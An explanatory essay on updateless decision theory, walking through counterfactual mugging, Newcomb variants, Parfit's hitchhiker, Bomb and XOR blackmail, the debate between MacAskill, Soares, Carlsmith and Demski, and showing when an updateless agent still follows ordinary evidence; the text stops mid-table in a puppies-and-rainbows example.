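# Updateless decision theory and evidence that a predictor does not respond to

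## What does it mean to decide without updating?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent that follows it makes a plan for every situation it might meet, judges the plan by the probabilities it held before learning which situation it was in, and then carries the plan out. Under most other theories, the agent learns first, revises its probabilities, and then chooses. The two procedures lead to the same acts in everyday decisions, but they can lead to different acts when someone else acts on a forecast of what the agent would do. UDT took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and much of the literature on it consists of forum posts and comment threads, alongside a few formal papers.

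### Expected utility, priors and policies

A decision theorist assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. For simplicity, let one dollar be worth one unit of utility. An action can lead to several outcomes, so the agent calculates its expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin, winning $30 on heads and losing $10 on tails. Betting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 and declining has 0, so the agent should bet.

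The two probabilities of one half are the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before it takes a given observation into account. Now suppose the agent catches sight of the coin before it has to answer. It can replace the prior by probabilities conditional on what it saw, and choose by those. This is updating. For a possible world w and an observation x, the rule is

P(w | x) = P(w and x) / P(x)

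When an agent updates on seeing x, it assigns probability zero to every world in which it would not have seen x, and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds proportionally so that they sum to one. An agent that sees tails therefore gives heads a probability of zero, concludes that the bet is certain to lose $10, and declines.

The agent could instead choose a policy before it observes anything. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation the agent might make, such as "accept on heads, decline on tails". Its ex ante value is its expected utility computed with the prior. For this policy, that is 0.5 × $30 + 0.5 × $0 = $15, and no other policy for the bet does better. So in this bet, an agent that picks the best policy beforehand behaves exactly like one that updates after observing the coin. In the Alignment Forum's *Updateless decision theories* (2016), Eliezer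 Yudkowsky makes the general claim that the two methods yield identical policies in normal problems and can differ only in some problems with predictors.

### Newcomb's problem

A predictor, in this literature, is someone or something that acts on a forecast of what the agent would do. Forum writers usually call it Omega and stipulate that it is honest and very good at forecasting. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left, and the contents of the boxes can no longer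 change.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own action as evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action. Taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes only box B. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes causal decision theory as the modern academic standard. An agent that follows this theory counts only what its action causes. Its choice cannot change what is in box B, so taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever probability it gives to that box being full. It therefore takes both, the predictor foresees this, and the agent typically gets $1,000.

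The quarrel between these theories is over how to treat the action. They treat observations alike. Write V for the utility the agent receives, x for what it has observed and a for an action. In the formulation of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent picks the action that maximises

evidential: E(V | observation = x, action = a)

causal: E(V | observation = x, do(action = a))

where E stands for the expected value, and "do" means that one sets the action by hand and lets only its effects change along with it. Both expressions are conditional on x. Both theories are therefore updateful: the agent chooses an action after updating on everything it has observed.

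In a variant due to Gary Drescher, box B is also transparent, and the predictor fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the evidential agent sees the million, it conditions on the money being there and takes both boxes, as the causal agent does. A predictor who can follow that reasoning leaves box B empty. The evidential agent took only one box when it could not see inside, and the observation alone explains why it now takes both.

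### Counterfactual mugging

In both versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent disposed to take one box can expect to receive the million. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent is asked to pay and will get nothing in return. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100. It explains that on heads it would have given the agent $10,000 if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent knows that Omega is honest and that Omega can work out what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. The agent's answer affects nothing else, and Omega will not come back. The agent could not commit itself in advance because it heard of the game only after the toss. Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so that readers do not suppose that a copy of the agent collects the prize in a parallel universe.

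| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Ex ante value | Value after updating on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, heads and tails each have probability one half, so paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. An agent that updates on tails gives heads no weight, so it counts only the $100 loss. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse, while an updateless agent pays.

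Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whether the agent is disposed to pay or to refuse, then paying has an expected value of $5,000 × q − $50 and refusing has an expected value of $5,000 × (1 − q). Paying therefore has the higher expected value when q exceeds 0.505. Philosophers separately dispute whether someone who already knows that the coin fell tails has any reason to act on this calculation. Nesov granted that paying seems absurd from the agent's position, and he ended his post by asking readers whether it counts as winning.

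AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, gives one account of what goes wrong with updating by drawing these problems as game trees. In the simplest trees, each node belongs to either chance or the player. Updating means greying out every branch that does not pass through the player's current state of information. This does no harm if the tree has only these two kinds of node and the player forgets nothing. AlephNeil then adds a third kind, a "telepathic robot", where what happens next depends on the player's strategy for some state of information, whether or not the player ever reaches that state. Counterfactual mugging has such a node on the heads branch, so an agent that sees tails and updates greys out a branch whose payoff still depends on what it does on tails.

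### The updateless rule and its origin

UDT keeps every branch in the sum. The agent chooses the policy

π* = argmax over π of Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π)

and, after observing x, does π*(x). "Argmax" means "the option with the highest value of", P(w) is the prior probability of world w (which beliefs should serve as the prior is itself in dispute), and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. The utility has to depend on the whole policy, because a predictor in w may respond to what the policy prescribes for an observation that the agent never makes in w. An updating agent, by contrast, picks the single act a with the highest value of Σ_w P(w | x) × U(w, a).

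*Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post, which posed the problem, to 19 March 2009, and Wei Dai's founding post, which proposed the procedure, to 13 August of the same year. A commenter under Nesov's post pointed to a 2007 report in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran attributed a case of the same form to Joshua Von Korff. Dai's post did not yet use the name UDT, and later accounts credit the theory to him and Nesov jointly.

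Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, framed the question in terms of an AI's source code. A program S receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Dai treats the universe as a larger program that calls S. The agent is uncertain which larger program it lives in, so it considers many. For each possible output, it works out how those programs would run if S returned that output on X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never revises the weights on those programs in light of X. Dai's worked example is counterfactual mugging with heads and tails swapped and $100 in the agent's account at the start. If the agent pays, its average balance over the two branches is ($0 + $10,100) / 2 = $5,050, and if it refuses, the average is $100, so the gap is again $4,950.

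This version chooses an output separately for each input, so its choices can be poorly coordinated, a flaw Dai corrected in February 2010. Suppose an agent sees a coin land and must say "left" or "right". A predictor works out what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays $20 if both answers are "right", $10 if both are "left", and nothing if they differ. An agent that expects its counterpart on the other branch to say "left" does best to say "left" too, and gets $10. An agent that compares whole policies chooses to say "right" however the coin lands, and gets $20. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the corrected procedure. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and stores the best one as f*. When it receives X, it returns f*(X). Soares and Fallenstein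 call the general idea policy selection.

Functional decision theory (FDT) belongs to the same family, and Yudkowsky and Soares name Dai's post among its forerunners. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function had a different output, and lets everything that depends on that function change too. Two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe that compute the same sum must agree, although neither acts on the other. A good predictor's model of the agent is related to the agent in the same way. If both calculators happen to be pink, their shared color is not a link of this kind. FDT treats observations much as UDT does. When the agent's observation changes from x to y, it does not condition its model of the world on y, but switches from considering changes to its function's output on input x to considering changes to the output on input y.

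The equation in the 2017 paper selects an act for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects a policy, but that the difference doesn't affect any of the problems in the paper. FDT and Dai's proposal differ more in how the agent knows what depends on its decision. An FDT agent must be given a graph of these dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider constructing such graphs perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Dai assigned the job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and did not specify how it would work.

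### Un-updating is not forgetting

An updateless agent still uses its evidence, although the name can suggest that it discards it. In the comments under Nesov's post, one reader thought the theory was essentially about fixing a policy now and never revising it, and found it obviously wrong to keep using an old prior. Another replied that an updateless agent can still act differently in different circumstances. This second reader took "updateless" to mean that an agent should act as its past self would have precommitted to act in the present situation.

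In the bet on the coin, an agent that saw the coin and then forgot the result must make the same choice whether the coin landed heads or tails, so it can expect at most $10. An updateless agent expects $15. It compares policies using the prior, which gives heads and tails probability one half each, and then uses its observation x to find the act π*(x) that the best policy π* assigns.

An agent un-updates when it chooses a policy as if its beliefs did not include some of the evidence it has. It still has that evidence and acts on it as the policy directs. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent knows that the coin landed tails, and so knows that this is when its policy requires it to hand over $100.

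### An observation that Omega never considered

Suppose it is raining when Omega asks for the money. Omega predicted whether the agent would pay on tails, and the prediction did not depend on the weather. The rain is then a side observation, something the agent sees besides the facts that define the predictor's offer. Read literally, the updateless rule still applies to the rain, so the agent weighs its policies by a prior that includes dry days, just as it includes heads.

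Yet the heads branch stayed in the calculation because Omega's conduct on heads depended on what the agent would do on tails. Nothing on a dry day seems to depend in this way on what the agent does in the rain. Dai had already noted that an agent can safely ignore a program that never calls it with its present input and is logically independent of its output, without setting that program's probability to zero. If the predictor's behaviour has nothing to do with an observation such as rain, must the agent un-update on that observation too, or may it take the rain as given?

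## Why not simply update on everything?

The simplest answer is that the agent should update on everything it observes, including the rain. It should then also update on the coin and keep its $100 in counterfactual mugging. On this updateful view, once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, a prize in the heads branch cannot make up for a loss in the tails branch, because the heads branch did not happen. The view also removes the need to work out which observations a predictor responds to, since the agent never sets any evidence aside.

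### Guaranteed Payoffs

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, supports the updateful view with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in, and how much utility each of its actions would bring, should take the action that brings the most. People need expected utility when they are uncertain about the outcomes, but an agent that knows the outcomes can simply compare them. MacAskill regards this as one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory and objects that FDT violates it. An updateless agent seems to violate it too when it sees tails and pays Omega.

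A Bayesian might object that nobody should be fully certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent gives probability one to whatever it counts as its evidence, and that one could state a very similar principle for near-certainty. He also rejects ex ante value as the standard of success. He sees little appeal in judging an agent by how well it does in possible worlds other than its own.

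Updateless agents often end up richer, but a defender of updating can say this is because they are given better options, not because they choose better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents this argument, though he would himself take one box in Newcomb's problem. Agents that take both boxes almost always face a choice between $1,000 and nothing, and they take the $1,000. Agents that take one box almost always take $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000. On this view, the predictor rewards agents for choosing badly, much as someone could pay people to believe that Paris is in Ohio without making the belief true.

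### Parfit's hitchhiker

The principle seems less convincing in a case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a ride to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to her. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once it has reached the city.

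A causal agent keeps the money because paying cannot cause a ride that has already happened. An evidential agent also keeps it, because it already knows it is in the city, and paying would only be evidence that it loses $1,000. Both choices follow Guaranteed Payoffs. But if these agents can foresee what they will do, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will usually leave them stranded. If she is right 99% of the time about both payers and non-payers, an agent disposed to pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent disposed to keep the money has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

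Many people feel that the agent should pay, but perhaps only out of gratitude or to keep a promise. Carlsmith therefore suggests replacing the driver with a hostile machine that has no consciousness, wants the agent to burn the money in the street, and destroys itself before the agent reaches the cash machine. Someone who would still burn the money does reject Guaranteed Payoffs.

Another problem with updating on everything is that it can give an agent reason to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem would pay for a blindfold. This conflicts with the common view among economists that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something.

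A commenter under MacAskill's post objected with a more ordinary bet. A good predictor offers a fair coin toss at two to one. If the agent calls correctly, it may demand $2, and if it calls wrongly, it may pay $1 or back out. The predictor honours the demand only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs always backs out after losing, so it never collects after winning and gives up an expected gain of 50 cents.

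### Bomb

MacAskill designed a case in which following the best prior policy looks much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never again face a choice that someone has predicted, so it has no reputation to protect and no future bargains to consider.

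Causal and evidential agents pay the $100 and live. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, knowing what will happen. If the agent's policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb, there will almost certainly be no bomb, and the agent will save $100. This policy has the higher ex ante value unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill finds the recommendation to take Left less plausible than even the worst recommendations of causal or evidential decision theory. Other academic philosophers also reject the theory. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that he refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which turned it down, and that he thinks the account is wrong.

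Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, replied that MacAskill describes the problem from the perspective of someone who has already updated. The stated error rate shows that other outcomes were possible, and Demski thinks they should count. He compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost cannot take back his stake, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still avoid the explosion by paying $100.

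Another commenter pointed out that the case is ambiguous, because MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so there would be a bomb only if the predictor had made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. Her prediction would not depend on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. An updateless agent would therefore gain nothing from a policy of taking Left despite the bomb, and would take Right. It would take Left only if the prediction was based on what it would do on seeing the bomb.

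### Can an agent be in the city and not pay?

Nate Soares, co-author of the FDT paper, denies that agents of this kind pass up guaranteed payoffs at all. His argument, made in a 2022 exchange with Carlsmith, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason in exactly the same way. In the FDT paper's version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because it will be $1,000 better off whatever its twin does. Soares answers that this agent has counted an impossible outcome, in which it defects and its twin cooperates. The twins always match, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better.

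He treats the hitchhiker in the same way. If the driver never errs, only two of the four combinations can occur.

| | Driver gives a ride | Driver leaves the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay in the city | Agent lives and loses $1,000 | Impossible |
| Agent would not pay in the city | Impossible | Agent dies in the desert |

An agent cannot reach the city and then not pay, so an agent that pays gives up nothing it could have had. The updateful agent believes it can save $1,000 by not paying because it holds its location fixed when it imagines keeping the money, although its location depended on whether it would pay. Soares thinks it should imagine dying in the desert instead.

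He supports this with a stranger example. Someone tells an agent, "You may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk." The cookie sounds better, but an agent that takes it makes the statement false, and the problem is incomplete until someone specifies what happens then. The hitchhiker at the cash machine has likewise been told, in effect, that it is going to pay, but this problem does specify that agents that would not pay die in the desert.

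Carlsmith suggested that the objector might add that the agent can see it is in the city, so it is false that it would be in the desert if it kept the money. Saying false things about what would happen seems even worse than saying odd things about what is rational. Soares accepted this as a legitimate objection to his position, unlike the charge about guaranteed payoffs. So he and MacAskill disagree about what would happen if the agent refused, and Guaranteed Payoffs cannot settle that, because applying the principle requires already knowing what each action would bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares had made a similar point about dominance, the principle that one should not choose an action if another is sometimes better and never worse. Which action counts as better depends on what one imagines changing along with the action.

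#### Splitting the problem into cases

Real drivers make mistakes, so it seems an agent could be in the city and not pay. Soares replies by splitting the problem into a case where the driver reasons accurately about the agent and one where she does not. He holds that causal, evidential and "logical" decision theorists (the last being his name for those who follow FDT and similar theories) all combine cases in the same way, and all agree that the agent should keep its money if the driver's judgement had nothing to do with the agent. Any disagreement must therefore be about the accurate case, where being in the city and not paying is impossible. Soares calls this a theorem, though he says he has jotted down the proof and not checked it by machine.

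Suppose the driver reasons correctly about the agent 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which makes her right 99% of the time overall. When she reasons correctly, a payer does $999,000 better than a non-payer. When she tosses the coin, payers and non-payers are equally likely to get a ride, and a payer loses $500 more on average. The overall advantage of paying is 0.98 × $999,000 − 0.02 × $500 = $979,010, which equals the difference between the two expected losses above.

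Carlsmith objected that a driver who tosses a coin and happens to be right is accurate in a sense, but the agent has no reason to pay her. He suggested that the reason to pay depends on whether her prediction was sensitive to the agent's choice, and Soares agreed. Carlsmith also doubted that one can always treat a predictor who is right a certain percentage of the time as a mixture of a perfect predictor and something else. Soares conceded that this works in most simple problems but not in all.

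Carlsmith worries mainly about an agent that accepts the division into cases but still keeps its money. The agent reasons that if it does not pay, it will turn out to be in the case where the driver's prediction was not sensitive to its choice, and that in that case it should not pay. Soares objects that this agent imagines it can control whether the driver was accurate. He adds that such an agent should expect to die in the desert in future problems of this kind, that it would pay to change itself beforehand, and that blackmailers could easily exploit it. Carlsmith said he was still confused about control.

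The argument therefore depends on where the 98% comes from. An agent that keeps this figure fixed while it compares its options will pay. An evidential agent conditions on being in the city and on not paying, which together rule out the accurate case. Likewise, in Bomb, an agent that sees the bomb and supposes that it takes Left must conclude that the predictor has erred. Splitting the problem into cases will not persuade someone who thinks the agent should use this conclusion.

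### XOR blackmail

Evidential agents have a problem of their own with updating. Soares and Fallenstein first described it using an artificial agent that trades shares and gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. In the later version by Yudkowsky and Soares, known as XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She then sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and it will not pay. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

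An evidential agent that receives the letter compares what it would expect given each action. Given the letter, if it pays, there are no termites and it loses only $1,000. If it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000, so it pays. Perfect knowledge of its own motives would not help, because the letter still links payment to a house without termites.

Now compare the policies before any letter arrives, with a 10% prior probability of termites.

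| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$100,900 |
| Refuse | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | −$100,000 |

An agent's policy affects when the letter comes, but the chance of termites is 10% either way. Refusing is better by $900 on average, so an agent that chooses its policy using its prior probabilities refuses. Carlsmith imagines the predictor trying this every day. Agents that pay get a letter every day they don't have termites, while agents that refuse get one only on days they do.

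Carlsmith contrasts this with a more aggressive predictor, who writes to everyone once a year. She puts termites in an agent's house if she predicts that the agent will not pay her $1,000, and otherwise leaves the house alone. Whether the house gets termites now depends on the agent's policy, and the best policy is to pay. An evidential agent pays and keeps its house free of termites. A causal agent refuses to pay because the termites are either there or not by the time the letter arrives, and it gets termites every year.

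In XOR blackmail, a causal agent updates on the letter and still refuses, because paying cannot remove termites, so the case does not count against every form of updating. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmail case in which updateful causal and evidential agents both pay. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the program is running, $1,000 is the smaller loss, and Guaranteed Payoffs again favours paying. Suppose the probability that she wrongly predicts payment from an agent that would refuse is 0.0009. An agent disposed to refuse then has an expected loss of $900, while an agent disposed to pay always loses $1,000.

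### Are there two questions here?

The two sides may be answering different questions, as MacAskill argues. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but does better by following rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces than by thinking only about checkmate. In his view, causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging acts, whereas the case for FDT mostly concerns which procedure would serve an agent best over its life.

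MacAskill's alternative, which he calls global causal decision theory, is to judge everything, including acts, characters and rules, by the expected utility it causes. One can then hold that not paying the driver is the right act, and also that the right sort of person to be is one who pays. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because one judgement is about an act and the other is about a character. He adds that the best disposition depends on the world, since nobody should want to be a follower of FDT if people burned such followers at the stake.

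Demski attributes a similar view to Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations with him. On this view, updateless decision theory applies the evidential standard to policies, while ordinary evidential decision theory applies it to actions. Because the two theories address different questions, it is not surprising that they give different answers.

In July 2026 a forum writer proposed renaming the updateless project "commitment theory". It would study how people should bind their future selves to make irrational choices, while decision theory would study which choices are rational. The writer invites readers to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Someone who keeps it will act as an FDT agent does, even in Bomb, without having to believe that choices affect the past. But the writer doubts that global causal decision theory can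 recommend acting this way in every case. Suppose someone meets counterfactual mugging with no prior disposition that covers it, and already knows that a deterministic coin fell tails. If they evaluate dispositions with that knowledge, they give the heads branch no weight, so a disposition to pay looks as wasteful as the payment. The writer also thinks that, even under the new name, anyone who wants to justify these choices as correct will eventually face the metaphysical questions again.

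Demski rejects the reconciliation, partly because of what he takes a decision problem to be and partly because of what he takes an agent to be. He thinks something is an agent chiefly because many of its parts serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide through water and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. The same holds for an agent's many decisions, so good advice should not set them against each other. In the hitchhiker case, an updateful agent in the desert would spend money on a device to force itself to pay later, and once in the city it would spend money to get rid of the device. A theorist who approves of both has treated one agent as two opponents. If policies and acts belong to the same agent, it is not enough to assess them separately.

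How much this proves depends on what "shared purpose" means. Demski first suggests that an agent is in conflict with itself if another way of deciding would be better from the standpoint of at least one of its decisions and worse from none. This test is too weak to show such a conflict in the hitchhiker who keeps the money. If the agent in the city judges by its updated beliefs, paying makes it $1,000 worse off, so switching to paying would be worse from the standpoint of that decision.

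Demski also sketches a different account, in which an agent's decisions all concern the same thing but don't necessarily rest on the same beliefs about it. The agent can be uncertain about what it ultimately cares about, and its observations may settle the question. For instance, it might care only about the real world, and learning how Omega's coin landed tells it which world that is. Such an agent may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without contradicting itself. Demski says he has not worked out the details. As it stands, his argument rules out treating acts and policies as unrelated subjects, but it allows some agents to update.

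### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that an agent about to meet Parfit's driver should, if it can, commit to paying. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would change itself to handle future predictions differently, yet go on reasoning causally about predictions already made. A commitment made after the prediction cannot cause it, so a causal agent sees no benefit in making one.

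They disagree about the later act. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it, and a theory that advises agents to do otherwise is a poor theory of rationality. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time. MacAskill accepts something close to this when he calls the disposition right and the act wrong.

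Carlsmith suspects that the remaining dispute is mostly over the word "rational", since everyone agrees about which commitments are useful. But he thinks the conflict is real for someone who has to act, such as a leader who threatened to destroy the world if invaded and now sees the invasion begin. The dispute is also about more than wording for an agent that had no chance to commit. If it hears of Omega's game only after the coin has landed, it must decide whether a commitment it never made gives it any reason to pay.

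## Does an updateless agent ignore ordinary evidence?

Most decisions involve no predictor, and for these a theory without updating can look useless. A doctor should treat a patient differently after a bad blood test, and a gambler should bet differently after looking at his cards. An agent that keeps using its initial probabilities seems to ignore such evidence. Vaniver, commenting on cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), argued that if UDT involves no updating, it is worthless, because "a decision theory that ignores evidence is terrible". If it involves some odd kind of updating, it is unclear how this differs from the normal kind. Vaniver added that someone at a blackjack table does not need to think about the cards they drew in other universes.

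In reply, cousin_it agreed that the player need not think about those universes. The updateless sum includes them, but what the player does with the present hand presumably doesn't affect what happens in them. They therefore add the same amount to the sum for every act, and don't change which act is best.

### The separation result

The ex ante value of a policy π is Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π), where each world w determines which observation the agent makes. Assume that the policy does not affect the probability of any world, and therefore of any observation. Assume also that in a world where the agent observes x, its payoff depends only on the act it takes there, so U(w, π) = u(w, π(x)). The agent can choose an act for each observation without restricting its choice for the others.

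Now group the worlds by what the agent observes in them. For a world in which it observes x, P(w) = P(x) × P(w | x), so

ex ante value of π = Σ_x P(x) × [ Σ_w P(w | x) × u(w, π(x)) ]

This sum has one term per observation, and each act π(x) appears only in the term for x, so changing that act leaves the other terms unchanged. The factor P(x) is the same for every act, so the agent maximises the sum by choosing, for each x, the act that maximises the bracket. The bracket is the act's expected utility conditional on x, which is what an updating agent maximises after it sees x.

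The agent can keep its prior throughout. For each act, it can add up the payoffs in all the worlds where it sees x, weighting each payoff by that world's prior probability, and then pick the act with the highest sum. An updating agent divides these sums by P(x), which leaves their order unchanged.

*Dealing with observations* (2026), a chapter of Aditya Mahajan's course notes on stochastic optimization, proves the same result in terms of costs. It also contains a partial converse. If every observation has a positive prior probability, every optimal policy must prescribe, for each observation, an act that is best by the updated probabilities. An updateless agent in such a problem must therefore follow the evidence. Evans's *Theory of Statistical Inference* (2026) proves the corresponding proposition in Bayesian statistics, that a statistician who minimises the expected loss given each possible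 set of data also minimises the loss expected beforehand.

Mahajan's example is a card game. A dealer shuffles four cards numbered 1 to 4, takes one and gives one to a gambler. The gambler looks at his own card and either folds, which ends the game, or challenges. If he challenges, he wins $1 with the higher card and loses $1 with the lower.

| Gambler's card | Chance of winning a challenge | Expected result of challenging | Best act |
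|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −$1.00 | Fold |
| 2 | 1/3 | −$0.33 | Fold |
| 3 | 2/3 | +$0.33 | Challenge |
| 4 | 1 | +$1.00 | Challenge |

The gambler has two possible acts for each of four cards, so there are sixteen policies. He could evaluate all sixteen over the twelve possible deals, or wait to see his card and consult one row of the table. Either way, he folds on 1 and 2 and challenges on 3 and 4. This policy is worth (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1) / 4, or about 33 cents a game.

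If he had to decide without looking, challenging would be worth nothing on average, so the look is worth those 33 cents. Under the two assumptions, more information can never lower the best ex ante value, because the agent can always choose a policy that prescribes the same act whatever it sees. Whitmeyer (2023) notes in *Bayes = Blackwell, Almost* that Bayes' law is the optimal way for someone who maximises expected utility to react to new information. Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2024) shows that, within a broad class of updating rules, Bayes' law is the only one under which more information is never worse in any decision problem and is always strictly better in some.

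Whitmeyer discusses a trivial rule under which an agent dogmatically holds a single belief whatever it learns. Vaniver's complaint describes this agent. A dogmatic gambler would play every card the same way, so looking at his card would be worth nothing to him. An updateless gambler also keeps his prior fixed, but his policy can prescribe a different act for each card.

Vaniver replied that the player can leave out the other universes only if it takes no effort to check that the present choice does not affect them. According to cousin_it, UDT defines what an agent should optimise and is not meant as an efficient method, much as defining real numbers by infinite expansions does not give a practical way to compute with them. Where the separation result holds, the agent can wait for x and compute only that entry in McAllister's mapping from inputs to outputs, instead of computing the full mapping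 in advance. Vaniver's point still applies, because an agent that takes this shortcut must have some reason to think that both assumptions are true.

An updateful theorist can also point out that, since UDT and causal decision theory agree in problems of this kind, success in ordinary decisions cannot be a reason to prefer UDT.

### What would the agent pay for a bet?

In another forum discussion, a reader asked whether an updateless agent would ever change the price it pays for a bet. In his example, the agent is offered a $1 lottery ticket after it has seen the ticket's numbers win. He wrote that he would stick with causal decision theory if UDT forbids the purchase.

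UDT does not forbid it. Take a slip that pays 1 if a hypothesis H is true and nothing otherwise, and suppose that a seller offers it at price c after the agent has seen evidence E. The offer does not depend on the agent's policy. A policy of buying after E adds this amount to the ex ante value:

P(H and E) × (1 − c) − P(not-H and E) × c = P(H and E) − c × P(E)

Declining adds zero, so buying is better whenever c is below P(H and E) / P(E), which is the definition of P(H | E). The best policy buys at any price up to the updated probability of H, even though every number in the calculation comes from the prior.

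Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.30, and E appears with probability 0.80 if H is true and 0.20 if H is false. Then P(H and E) = 0.24 and P(not-H and E) = 0.14. Before looking for E, the agent will pay up to 0.30 for the slip. If it looks and sees E, it will pay up to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If it looks and E is absent, it will pay up to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. An onlooker who inferred the agent's beliefs from these prices would conclude that it had updated. For the lottery ticket, E is seeing the winning numbers and P(H | E) is close to one, so the agent will pay almost the full prize.

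The reader then showed that an agent that kept its prices fixed would be certain to lose money. His example concerned rival theories about the number of observers in the universe, but the arithmetic works for any hypothesis H with a prior of one half and evidence E that appears exactly when H is true. Beforehand, the agent pays 0.50 for a betting slip worth 1 if H and E are both true, and 0.25 for another worth 0.50 if E does not appear. Both prices are fair under the prior. If E appears, the agent still values H at one half, so it sells back the first slip for 0.50 and loses the 0.25 it paid for the second. If E does not appear, it collects 0.50 after spending 0.75, so it again loses 0.25.

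An updateless agent would not follow this plan, because the plan's ex ante value is −0.25. Once E has appeared, the slip on H and E is certain to pay 1, so the best policy is to keep it unless someone offers at least 1.

### Puppies and rainbows

Evidence can also be about what is valuable. Demski reports an exchange with cousin_it about a superintelligent AI that follows UDT. Its designers do not know whether they ultimately value puppies or rainbows, and rainbows are easier to make. A critic might expect the AI to fill the universe with rainbows whatever it later learns, because rainbows have the higher expected value under its prior.

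To test this, cousin_it supposed that there are two possible worlds, each with a prior probability of one half, and that the AI observes which one it is in. In puppy-world, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 and rainbows are worth nothing. In rainbow-world, rainbows are worth 100 and puppies are worth nothing.

| Policy | Value in puppy-world | Value in rainbow-world | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
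| Always make puppies | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 | 50 |
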